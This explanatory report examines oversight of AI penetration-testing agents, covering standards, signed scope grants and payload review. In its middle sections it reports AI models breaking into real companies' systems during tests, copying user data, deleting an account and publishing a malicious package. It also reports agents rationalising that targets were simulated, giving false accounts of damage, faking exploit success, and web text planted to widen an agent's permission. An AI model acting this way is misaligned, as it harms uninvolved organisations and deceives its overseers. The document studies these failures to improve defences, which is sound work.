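Mandatory approval gates apply only to L1 and L2. At L3, permission is given in advance for kinds of action, much as it is for human testers. A separate requirement for a human decision before any irreversible action does not specify a level and belongs to the lowest tier, so it appears to apply even to an L4 platform. This requirement is sensible because a mistaken scan does little lasting damage, but the clinics cannot undo the deletion of records they have not backed up.

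Another requirement, according to its title, is for a decision timeout and "default-safe behavior" when nobody answers, which presumably means that silence counts as a refusal. Astra, a company that sells an autonomous testing platform, reports that the operator has 15 minutes to respond to a request to exploit a flaw or move to another machine. That is plenty of time to find an address on a list but very little to understand an unfamiliar exploit, given that Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up two of them. An operator who has to decide that quickly will need evidence prepared beforehand, or she will have to rely on the agent's summary.

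The tiers put the oversight requirements in an odd order. Thirteen of the 19 are in the lowest tier, including live monitoring, a kill switch and a list of who may approve what. Requirements for approvers' training and qualifications start only at the second tier. So does the requirement to reduce alert fatigue, which is a "should" where most of the others are a "must". A platform could therefore meet the lowest tier with untrained approvers who see far too many requests. People quickly stop noticing repeated warnings, so the fatigue requirement arguably belongs in the lowest tier with the approval gates. Every platform must also check after an attack that the target is intact, but the requirement to track and reverse its own changes starts only at the second tier.

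OWASP does not certify anyone, and it accepts a company's assessment of its own product. Astra itself warns buyers that, without evidence, a claim to meet the standard is indistinguishable from marketing. In an optional appendix, the *Evidence Request Checklist*, OWASP suggests that buyers ask for a sample approval record for a higher-risk action and check that such actions pause until someone decides. For human oversight, however, it does not suggest asking for an example of a refused action or the share of planted requests that reviewers caught. One approval record shows that an approval step exists, but a reviewer who approved every request without reading it would produce the same record.

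Astra has an interest in this project. OWASP (2026) names Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma as its leaders, and both work for Astra. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an anonymous essay published in the month the project launched, complains that every leader, technical reviewer and named contributor came from Astra. It calls the result a strong first draft from a biased source, which seems fair. People who build these platforms know how the platforms fail, but they also have a reason to write rules that their own platform already satisfies. By late November 2026 the project had 14 contributors, but it was still at version 0.1.0 and OWASP classed it as an incubator project, its label for early work.

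A second standard, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), covers whether a buyer can rely on the results of an automated test. The Alliance, an industry nonprofit, published it on 4 November. A buyer needs to know both whether the results are reliable and whether the test is safe, because a test can do damage and still produce an accurate report, or do no damage and miss most of the flaws.

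Under the Alliance's standard, a finding counts as confirmed only if someone reproduces it, or examines evidence captured at the time, without relying on the agent's account. Agreement between several parts of the same AI system does not count. For the stronger claims, an evaluator compares what the agent tested with a list of the target's systems that does not come from the agent alone. Otherwise an agent that overlooked half the network could report that it had tested everything it found.

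These are good rules about evidence, and both auditors and people who approve exploits could use them. But the Alliance states that certification under its standard must not be presented as an assurance of safety. Nobody can be certified yet, because the companion documents that evaluators need do not exist. All four of the standard's named authors and contributors work for Terra Security, which sells an AI testing platform and advertises it in its *AI Pentesting Guardrails*.

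The Cloud Security Alliance has also loosened its position on autonomy. In January, its *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) advised that an agentic pentesting system "must not be fully autonomous" and should need human approval for any ambiguous or high-risk step, and for anything it does after breaking in. The November standard includes a class for agents that work without human help until someone reviews the results. It still requires safety oversight of these agents, and the duty to monitor and interrupt them is stricter than for any other class.

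### What the law requires

Only the owner's authorisation is mandatory for everyone, because criminal law requires it. DORA and the detailed regulation under it bind the financial firms that authorities select for testing. Most of the rest is voluntary. Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's guide, and national authorities can choose whether to adopt the TIBER-EU framework, although following TIBER-EU is now a standard way to meet the DORA requirements. The two new standards for autonomous testing have no legal force of their own, but a buyer can write either into a contract, and OWASP numbers its requirements so that contracts can cite them.

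Companies that handle card payments must by contract follow the card industry's security standard, which requires regular penetration tests. ZeroThreat, another seller of testing tools, points out that such standards mostly regulate who the testers are and do not directly restrict automation. A qualified tester might therefore comply even if an agent did all the work.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, probably does not cover these tools. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding and stopping them, and it specifically mentions automation bias. But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as hiring, credit, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, not penetration testing. Infrastructure is the closest category, but under the Act's preamble,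 components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so even an agent that attacks a power company's network would normally fall outside the list. An agent that also scored individual employees on how they responded to fake phishing emails might be covered, because the list includes systems that evaluate workers.

A company could still adopt the same ideas voluntarily. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is a draft European standard on human oversight that is not tied to any sector. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a contributor's post on a discussion site run by the European Commission, argues that an approval step alone does not demonstrate effective oversight. A company should be able to show what the reviewer saw when she decided. This evidence would be useful for exploit approvals too, because investigators could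 tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never received one.

### When the tester is an agent

All of these procedures depend on a tester who notices when something looks odd. A human tester who follows a link from the clinics' website and lands on a login page with another company's name on it will probably stop and call someone. The rules of engagement don't need to mention that page, because she already understands that it may belong to a different company and that she could go to jail for attacking it.

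An agent may well recognise the other company's name, but it cannot be sent to prison, and whoever runs it will bear the consequences. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance advised that contracts and insurance should explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions. Such terms settle who pays and give the testing firm a reason to be careful, but they do not make the agent hesitate.

Developers have tried to turn the telephone call into software. An agent built by Rapid7, a security company, checks every action against the authorised scope and reports systems outside it without probing them. It also classifies proposed tests as non-destructive, destructive or ambiguous, and a person must approve the last two kinds. OWASP similarly requires a platform to consult a person when it cannot confidently determine whether something is in scope. Both arrangements are weak because they rely on the software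 to recognise doubtful cases. If an agent misidentifies a server's owner without registering any doubt, or classifies a destructive test as non-destructive, nobody will be asked to approve the action. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of coverage, and a more careful approver would not fix it.

An agent can also accept permission from a source that has no right to give it. The essay raises the risk that a target's own web pages will contain text claiming to extend the agent's permission to another system. A human tester would find that suspicious, but a language model may take it as an instruction. OWASP's lowest tier includes requirements to reject such claims and to keep the enforcement of scope fixed. The essay argues that this fits badly with L4, where a platform is supposed to discover new targets and adjust its scope as it goes. The two can coexist if the owner sets an outer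 boundary, such as every machine the clinics own, and the agent picks its targets within it. Somebody then has to establish what the clinics own, and establishing ownership was the hard part in Iowa.

Speed is a further difficulty. Weekly progress reports make sense in an attack that lasts three months, but according to the Alliance, an AI penetration test takes hours instead of days, so it would be over before the first weekly meeting. A control team can compare the defenders' alerts with the testers' diary when the testers are a few people working office hours, but it would need an automatic, searchable log for an agent that takes dozens of actions a minute.

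An AI agent cannot meet the EU's conditions for testers, because it has no references or years of experience. A bank that bought one would still need qualified people to run it and answer for it. The Alliance's standard forbids anyone to present even its most demanding tier as a full red team exercise, because that tier leaves out break-ins to buildings and attempts to fool staff. An agent that worked through a bank's whole network would therefore have done only part of what some red team frameworks call for.

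### Evidence that the procedures work

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing penetration tests that followed these procedures with tests that did not. Such a study would be difficult because testers and clients usually promise each other confidentiality, threat-led tests of banks are secret by design, and no public register lists tests that went wrong. Firms that write careful rules of engagement are probably careful in other ways too, so a lower accident rate among them would not prove that the rules were responsible.

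Red teams have attacked the live systems of European financial firms under TIBER-EU since 2018 without any widely known disaster. That is mildly reassuring, but a bank whose test caused an outage would have little reason to announce it. These attacks were also carried out by experienced people under close supervision, so it would be rash to assume that AI agents would be as safe.

The best reason to trust the procedure is that some of its parts can clearly prevent harm. A hosting firm can keep its servers out of the test by refusing permission, provided that the testers obey. A control team leader who can reach the testers at any hour can end an attack that is hurting customers. The authorisation letter's value is less clear, beyond preventing a misunderstanding with the police. In Iowa, deputies accepted the letter at first, but the testers were still arrested.

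DORA could produce better evidence within a few years. The authorities approve the attack plans and see the results, so they can count how many tests went out of scope, how many the control team suspended and how many disrupted a service. They could publish those totals without naming any bank.

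## Does confirming the target prevent attacks on the wrong systems?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations that had never agreed to a test. OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic was checking its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs of security tests in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, and four of the six involved the same organisation. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

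All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the goal is to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, had built them. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the flag. Anthropic describes no point at which a person confirmed a new target during a run.

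### What the models did

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of that business's users, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The model attacked the same business in three other runs of the exercise.

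Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most programmers use to install Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. To open an account there, the model took more than a thousand actions, trying email providers and looking for a phone number and the money to pay for one. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to enter the company's database.

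The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model. Its target machine shut down on a 24-hour timer, so the model searched elsewhere for the flag. It scanned about 9,000 targets and concluded that the machines near its own belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It broke into one company's system and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a fourth incident, which Anthropic's earlier search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a stranger's machine. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness kept the run going, and it tried to quit seven more times. After finding this run, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

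### The wrong company with the right name

An OpenAI model made the same mistake, apparently in the same exercise. OpenAI (2026) describes an Irregular test, intended to be offline, in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The model broke into the website at that domain, then found and used credentials to operate it. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google has confirmed its Gemini models entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Meta has disclosed a break-in of its own.

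Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the name collision involved a few of its customers and that different models attacked the same domain. It says that it normally checks whether a fictional name belongs to a real company, but this time the check missed the domain, which it describes as not widely known. However, checking whether a domain is registered takes seconds and works just as well for obscure ones. A stricter check before the first run could probably have caught an exact match.

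Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found three different explanations in Irregular's account: its staff made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, or somebody registered it after Irregular had written the exercise. He told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that Irregular's promised remedy, rechecking names before each run, would directly address only the last. This is slightly harsh, since a recheck might also catch a name that somebody overlooked the first time, but only if it is more careful than the original search.

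Even a perfect check of the target's name would have left some risk. In one run, a model went to a site whose name was similar to the target's, and no company can clear every similar name. Irregular also says that the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. A check at the start cannot cover a target that the agent has yet to discover. In the run that Anthropic studied, the agent began with the right target and left it much later, which Irregular says usually happened after hundreds of turns.

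A check on each new system could have caught the mistake. A reviewer who saw the real company's address beside the list of internal addresses would have noticed that they did not match. People make this kind of comparison fairly well, as the workers who checked emissions figures showed. If the request had contained only the company's name, the reviewer might well have approved it, because the name was right. The agent relied on the name and on being able to reach the site, but neither is evidence that the owner had agreed.

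### Fifteen strangers and 9,000 addresses

A reviewer could not have confirmed the victims before Mythos 5 published its package, because nobody had identified them. The model did not choose the 15 systems that ran the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to look for malware, which was lucky, because anyone could have downloaded it. When the model published the package, it also did not know that the company whose database it later entered existed.

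However, she could have stopped the upload to PyPI, a real service whose owner had not agreed to take part. She could also have intervened earlier, when the agent first contacted an outside email provider, more than a thousand actions before the package appeared. Neither service was a target in the ordinary sense, so if a form had asked which system the agent intended to attack, the agent could have truthfully named the fictional company. Target confirmation therefore has to cover every outside system the agent uses, including those it only passes through on the way to a target.

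The research model's scan covered too many addresses for a person to check during a run. Spending one minute on each of 9,000 addresses would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, while the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Many checks would take longer than a minute, because public records for a cloud address usually name the cloud provider, not the customer who rents the machine. The reviewer would often have to ask the provider or give up.

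She could have refused the whole scan at once, because the exercise did not need it. That would have been easy if anyone had written down which machines were in scope. The clinics' test is harder, because most of the new addresses an agent finds there probably do belong to the clinics. After approving 200 of them, a reviewer may miss one that belongs to the payment company, because people often miss rare targets.

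### Limits that the agent cannot change

A person who confirms targets can judge only the ones she is shown. A network limit, which is a firewall or similar barrier outside the agent's control, allows traffic only to listed systems, so it also covers connections that nobody submits for approval. It is also well suited to rare failures. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, much rarer than any search target in Wolfe's experiments.

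Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This is hard to dispute, since the models reached every victim over the internet. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. And the research model reached the internet through the machines it was attacking, so restricting only the agent's own machine would not have been enough.

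Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, which was how the environment was configured. Outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to keeping security tests offline by default and to verifying this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision, to find gaps.

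The same rules require every prompt to state what is in and out of scope. Evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the false claim is worse than saying nothing about it, because it gives the model a reason to assume real systems are simulated.

A clear written scope is worth having, but the agent still decides whether to follow it. In July, Anthropic thought that one would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether, which now looks optimistic. Its researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute also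 strayed outside a scope that their prompt had spelled out, although the prompt had not said how they could use the internet.

### A signed scope

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes taking that decision away from the agent and giving it to the harness. The client's permission becomes a signed digital file, or grant. It identifies the client's signing key, the operator, the test and the permitted systems, and it sets the most severe kind of action allowed and the dates on which the grant starts and ends. The harness compares every action with the grant before letting it through. In simplified form:

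action allowed = valid signature AND in date AND not reused AND issued to this harness AND within the grant AND within the local settings

All six conditions have to hold. The local settings can therefore narrow the scope, for example by excluding the clinics' backup server, but they cannot add a system that the grant leaves out. The agent's own conclusions during the test cannot add one either, so a statement on a web page that the agent has wider permission should have no effect.

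The paper calls this property enforced authorisation and tests it on NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos developed. The tests involved no AI model. They presented the harness with six situations:

| Situation | Intended result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grant | Accept | Accepted |
| Altered grant | Refuse | Refused |
| Grant signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
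| Expired grant | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
| Extra system outside the grant | Remove from scope | Removed |
| Main target outside the grant | Refuse | Scanned |

The last result shows a serious gap. The harness restricted which systems the agent could add later, but it did not check the one the operator entered at the start, and it logged the start of that test as allowed. An operator who mistyped the clinics' address could have sent the agent to a stranger's website with a valid grant on file. Dos Santos rates the property as only partly achieved and names this gap as the first thing to fix.

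The paper lists harder cases, such as a link that redirects to another site or an address record that changes during the test, but gives no results for them. Its one detailed example of a complete test, against a public website built for practice, used no grant. The harness only partly confines commands that an agent writes itself, which is a good reason to keep a firewall outside it. dos Santos found no signed grant in the published material on four other systems, including PentestGPT, but did not review all of their code.

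NeuroSploit's signatures also don't prove that the client gave permission. The client and the testing firm currently share one secret key, so the firm could have signed its own permission. Dos Santos recommends a kind of signature that only the client can produce. That would settle who gave permission, but the client might still lack the right to give it, as the Iowa case showed.

Software also enforces any mistakes in the list. If an exercise's list contained only the fictional company's domain name, a firewall working from that name could let the agent through to a real company that had registered it. Listing numerical addresses can also expose the wrong systems, because a hosting firm may put several customers' websites on one address or give an old address to a new customer. Somebody still has to establish what is on the list and who owns it, which is manageable when the list has 20 entries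 and the test has not begun. After that, the firewall can check each connection, and the reviewer needs to look only at requests to add entries.

### Can the agent notice the mistake itself?

The three models Anthropic described in July behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly on the grounds that the date on the machines was in 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack. Gemini also ended each of its three intrusions after determining that the company was real, according to a news report quoted in *Gemini Hacked Three Companies in First Known Breakout by Google’s AI* (Willison, 2026).

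Anthropic noted that the pattern is consistent with newer models being more careful, but warned that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison". The models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them had only one run each.

The September assessment showed that the caution was justified. Researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised the real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim that the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, without the surrounding story, it classified 79% as coming from real systems,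 but during the run it had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

The replays of Opus 4.7 are the most useful for designing a check. With nothing changed, it acted against the real company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old lowered this only to 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so further proof that it was real made little difference. A confirmation step that checks only whether a system is real would have missed this problem.

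The researchers also paused the run and asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, and it said yes 75% of the time. They then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model answered every time that it did not. Asking an agent to name the source of its permission takes little effort and seems worth doing. However, the second question was leading, and Anthropic found that changes in wording affected the models' answers. An agent's answer is also not independent evidence, so a reviewer should ask to see the authorisation itself.

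Two newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but they still need other checks. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. All these figures come from Anthropic, which relied heavily on language models to grade the results. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

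Giving agents a way to quit may be an easier improvement. In two of the four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after losing its target. When researchers changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Anthropic's new rules also require evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it. Penetration testers could similarly check that the target is online and tell the agent that "I could not reach it" is an acceptable result.

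### The cost to realism

Irregular argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. This cannot excuse the incidents here, since Irregular says it provided the access unintentionally, but the general point is fair. If a model performs badly only because it could not download a tool, its developer may underestimate how much it would help a criminal and release it with weaker safeguards.

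Evaluators can recover some of the realism lost without internet access by copying tools and documentation onto a server inside the sandbox. They cannot foresee everything an inventive agent might want, so some attacks that would work outside the sandbox will still fail in it. Anthropic's rules can allow internet access in some tests, depending on whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Safety then depends on live supervision instead of the firewall, and that supervision has to work quickly because the agent's next connection may reach a stranger's system.

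An isolated environment may also look fake. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that the environment was not real, or at least that the people in it were not. A test that a model recognizes as fake may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when its actions have real consequences. This is a bigger problem for tests of a model's restraint than for tests of its skill, because an exploit that works on an accurate copy of a program should also work on the original.

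The objection is weaker for a paid penetration test. A firewall would keep the clinics' agent, but not a criminal, away from the payment company's machines, so the test might miss a serious flaw. But a human tester would have to leave those machines alone too. If the clinics want the payment page tested, they can ask the company that owns it for permission and add it to the grant.

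## Can a reviewer tell what a payload will do?

An exploit can hit the right server and still do more than the server's owner agreed to. Payload review is meant to prevent this. Before anyone runs the code, the reviewer has to establish that it does what the agent described and nothing else, and that the owner can limit and undo its effects.

Suppose the clinics' agent submits an exploit with the note "retrieves one dummy patient record as proof of access". The code may not exploit anything, in which case the clinics get a false alarm. It may retrieve the record and also leave behind a new administrator account. Or it may match the note but lock the appointments table while it runs, so nobody can book. Before the code runs, the reviewer has to rule out that it copies real patients' records, because the clinics cannot undo that the way they can restore a deleted table from a backup.

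### A command and its effects

Approval prompts usually show the reviewer a command, which may reveal little about what will happen when it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents mishandling files, mostly while helping people write software. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as wiped drives and deleted documents. The others describe demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses with no known victim.

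User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt gave the user too little information (some reports belong to both groups). In one case, the agent asked to run a script with a routine name, and the prompt showed the name but not the code. In another, a user had asked an agent to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense line of script that looked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The user could have worked out from that line what the script would do, but it would have taken effort.

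The same command can also have different effects on different machines. A command that builds a program may run code from every component the program uses, and any of them could be malicious. Agent developers have written filters that sort commands by their text, and Zhong and colleagues list such filters as a cause in 52 reports. A reviewer who sees only the text may misjudge what a command will do, just as these filters can.

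The agent is often no better informed than the reviewer. In 68% of the cases where the reports recorded its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, nobody could fully recover the data. But people chose to report these failures, so the figures don't show how often prompts fail. Someone who read a prompt and refused a destructive command had little reason to report it.

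### Four approval screens

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better evidence leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media to review actions that an AI agent proposed while handling email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

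Many of the harmful requests looked fine by themselves. In the main example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem. A reviewer could be misled in the same way by an exploit that fetches "the test record" after the agent has overwritten that record with a real patient's data.

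| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

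Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. Organising that evidence seemed to help further and saved about five seconds per decision, but its effect on approvals is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes no effect. For violations that depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

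Reviewers with more evidence also refused more harmless requests and found the work more demanding. In a queue where two of 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer with the last screen's error rates would refuse one or two harmful requests and about 141 harmless ones. She would probably do worse, because people miss targets more often when they are rare.

The volunteers were unpaid and judged office tasks instead of exploits, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to payload review. Still, a reviewer who sees only a short description seems unlikely to do well, since the volunteers who saw only short descriptions approved more than half of the harmful office requests.

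In the researchers' design, a separate monitor provides the evidence by recording what the agent does. They also let this monitor block actions without a person involved. The number of runs in which an agent carried out a harmful action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one AI model and from 58 to 7 with another. With the monitor, each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. If a rule is clear enough for software to apply this well, a person adds little by applying it again. However, the monitor needs complete records. When the researchers withheld some, it caught 64% of the violations that spanned several steps, down from 86%.

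### Finding flaws by reading code

Exploit code can run to hundreds of lines, and programmers are not very good at spotting security problems even in ordinary code. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. The code wrote unencrypted passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with an outdated method that attackers can break.

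In one code review experiment, 3% of reviewers with no special instructions found a password leak and 21% found an outdated method. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised these figures to 46% and 61%. Adding a checklist made no significant difference, even one tailored to the code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common flaw, but many found it once they knew it was there.

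A payload reviewer always knows that she is looking for harm, so the higher figures are a better guide to her performance. Even by those figures, about half of the reviewers missed the password leak in a program only a few pages long.

Experience seems to help. The one person who found the leak without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Two security engineers who tried the task while the researchers were developing it found both flaws, though two people is a tiny sample. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the leak, either because the extra time helped or because more careful reviewers tend to take longer; both explanations are possible.

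These were the kind of flaws that programmers introduce by accident. Code written to deceive a reviewer is presumably harder to catch. It is harder still in an exploit, where the reviewer expects to find attack code. For example, a line that takes control of a server would look alarming in a registration form but normal in an exploit.

### Exploits that attack their users

Testers often download exploits from GitHub, a code-sharing website, and an agent with internet access could do the same. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied 20,423 repositories, or collections of code, that offered exploits for known vulnerabilities. Extrapolating from a sample, they estimated that about 508 (2.5%) attacked the person who ran them, for example by stealing data. This is a lower bound because they counted only repositories in which an analyst could confirm a malicious program or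 web link.

Antivirus software is of limited use here. In that sample, a widely used scanning service flagged 281 programs and web links, but the analyst could confirm only 43 as malicious. Exploits often include hacking tools for legitimate reasons, so scanners also flag harmless exploits.

Even the researchers' own counts have varied a lot. The first version of their earlier study found 4,893 malicious repositories out of 47,313, a widely quoted figure that appears in HKCERT's *Thousands of GitHub repositories deliver fake PoC exploits with malware*. The revised version, *Beyond the Surface* (2022), found 899 out of 47,285, or 1.9%. Malicious repositories did not differ reliably from the others in how many users had "starred" or copied them, so popularity did not help identify them.

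Exploits that don't work are much more common, at least after a famous flaw becomes public. In December 2025, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a serious vulnerability in React, which many companies use to build websites. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, reviewed the public React2Shell exploits by hand. Within a week it had approved 128 and blocked 127, according to Baines in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*. Almost all of the first wave was useless AI-written code.

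Black recounts in *Reacting to Shells* that security firms took one AI-written fake for a real exploit and based their attack-detection rules on it. Their customers may have thought they had protection when they had none. VulnCheck's researchers quickly rejected the fake, partly because it did not match the changes in the official fix. The fix was useful evidence because it came from React's developers, independently of whoever had published the fake.

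### Running the exploit on a copy

A reviewer can also run the exploit on an isolated copy of the target and record which files change, which new accounts appear and which connections the code attempts. She then compares this record with the agent's description. Running the exploit to see its effects is much easier than predicting them from the code.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, it kept every change available for review, and the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agents like part of the task, which is a good reason to have a person review the changes too. Holding back changes does not protect secrets, because reading a password cannot be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent opens a file that contains them.

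A trial run should also show whether the exploit works, but its result can be wrong. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on writing exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. The exploit appeared to work in 116 of 338 runs, but only 65 of those exploits reached the vulnerable code, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. Some exploits attacked an imitation of the vulnerable program that the model had written. Others created the expected file without using the vulnerability, or reported success whatever happened. The sample was small and the models dated from 2025, but a reviewer who looks only for a success message is still relying on the agent's own report.

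It therefore helps if someone other than the agent runs the test. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents 96 false bug reports and asked them to prove each bug or give up. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the reports and Codex 85%. The paper's own system examines each report first, then passes any proof to a separate AI checker, which runs it again in a fresh environment without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Using the same models, this system rejected 85% and 96% of the false reports.

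The comparison is slightly unfair because the system had already rejected half of the false reports. It did about as well on the other half, which came from human users, rejecting 83% and 98% of them. It also gave up on roughly three in ten genuine bugs, though it still produced more valid proofs than the coding agents alone.

Running a payload can give very reliable evidence of what it does if the test is well designed. *SmartPoC* (2025) describes a system that checks exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, by running each exploit and recording what happens. Experts upheld about 98% of its confirmations. But the paper warns that an AI can pass such a test by altering the target instead of exploiting it. The reviewer or a colleague should therefore set up the copy of the target and keep the agent from modifying it before the test.

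Even a faithful copy differs from the live system. The clinics' real website has patients using it, a connection to the payment company and probably some forgotten settings. An exploit that behaves well in a trial on the copy may behave differently on the live site, by accident or by design. The trial shows only what the code did that time, so the reviewer still has to read the code, especially any parts that did not run. The isolation also has to hold, and it failed in the incidents of July 2026.

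### A harmless payload

The reviewer's job is easier if the payload can do little damage. The clinics' testing firm could write a short payload that fetches one invented record and stops, and use it in every test. The reviewer would already know the payload, so she could spend her time on the code that gets the agent in. That code can still do harm, for instance by crashing the server before the payload runs.

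The proof has to be something the agent cannot easily fake. Creating an empty file is a weak test, as the false successes in Gezgin and colleagues' experiment showed. The clinics could instead put a random number in the invented record without telling the agent what it is. If the agent reports the right number, it has almost certainly read the record. The reviewer can then run the same exploit on a patched copy. If the exploit still appears to succeed, the agent is getting the number some other way, and its explanation of the vulnerability is wrong or incomplete.

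A harmless payload proves access but does not show what an attacker could do with it, such as delete every appointment at the clinics. A manager may be reluctant to pay for an urgent repair when the only evidence is that someone fetched one fake record. The firm can demonstrate the deletion on the isolated copy, where the appointments are not real.

### When expert review can work

Expert review works best when there are few exploits to review. VulnCheck reviewed 255 repositories in a week, but they all concerned one flaw and many were variations on the same working exploit. It also published no estimate of how many repositories it had misjudged. Each of the 948 Linux exploits from GPT-6 Cyber would probably take far longer to review, because each used a different vulnerability.

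Software can reduce the number of exploits an expert has to read. Zhao and colleagues started with about 2,700 bug reports, most of them wrong or duplicates. Using their system, three of the researchers narrowed these to 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108 so far. A firm could discard every exploit that fails on a clean copy of the target software before asking an expert to read the rest.

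An expert reviewer needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as her own record of a trial run or the official fix for a known flaw. She also needs enough time to examine that evidence. A firm has little excuse for rushing her, because it can delay running the exploit until she finishes.

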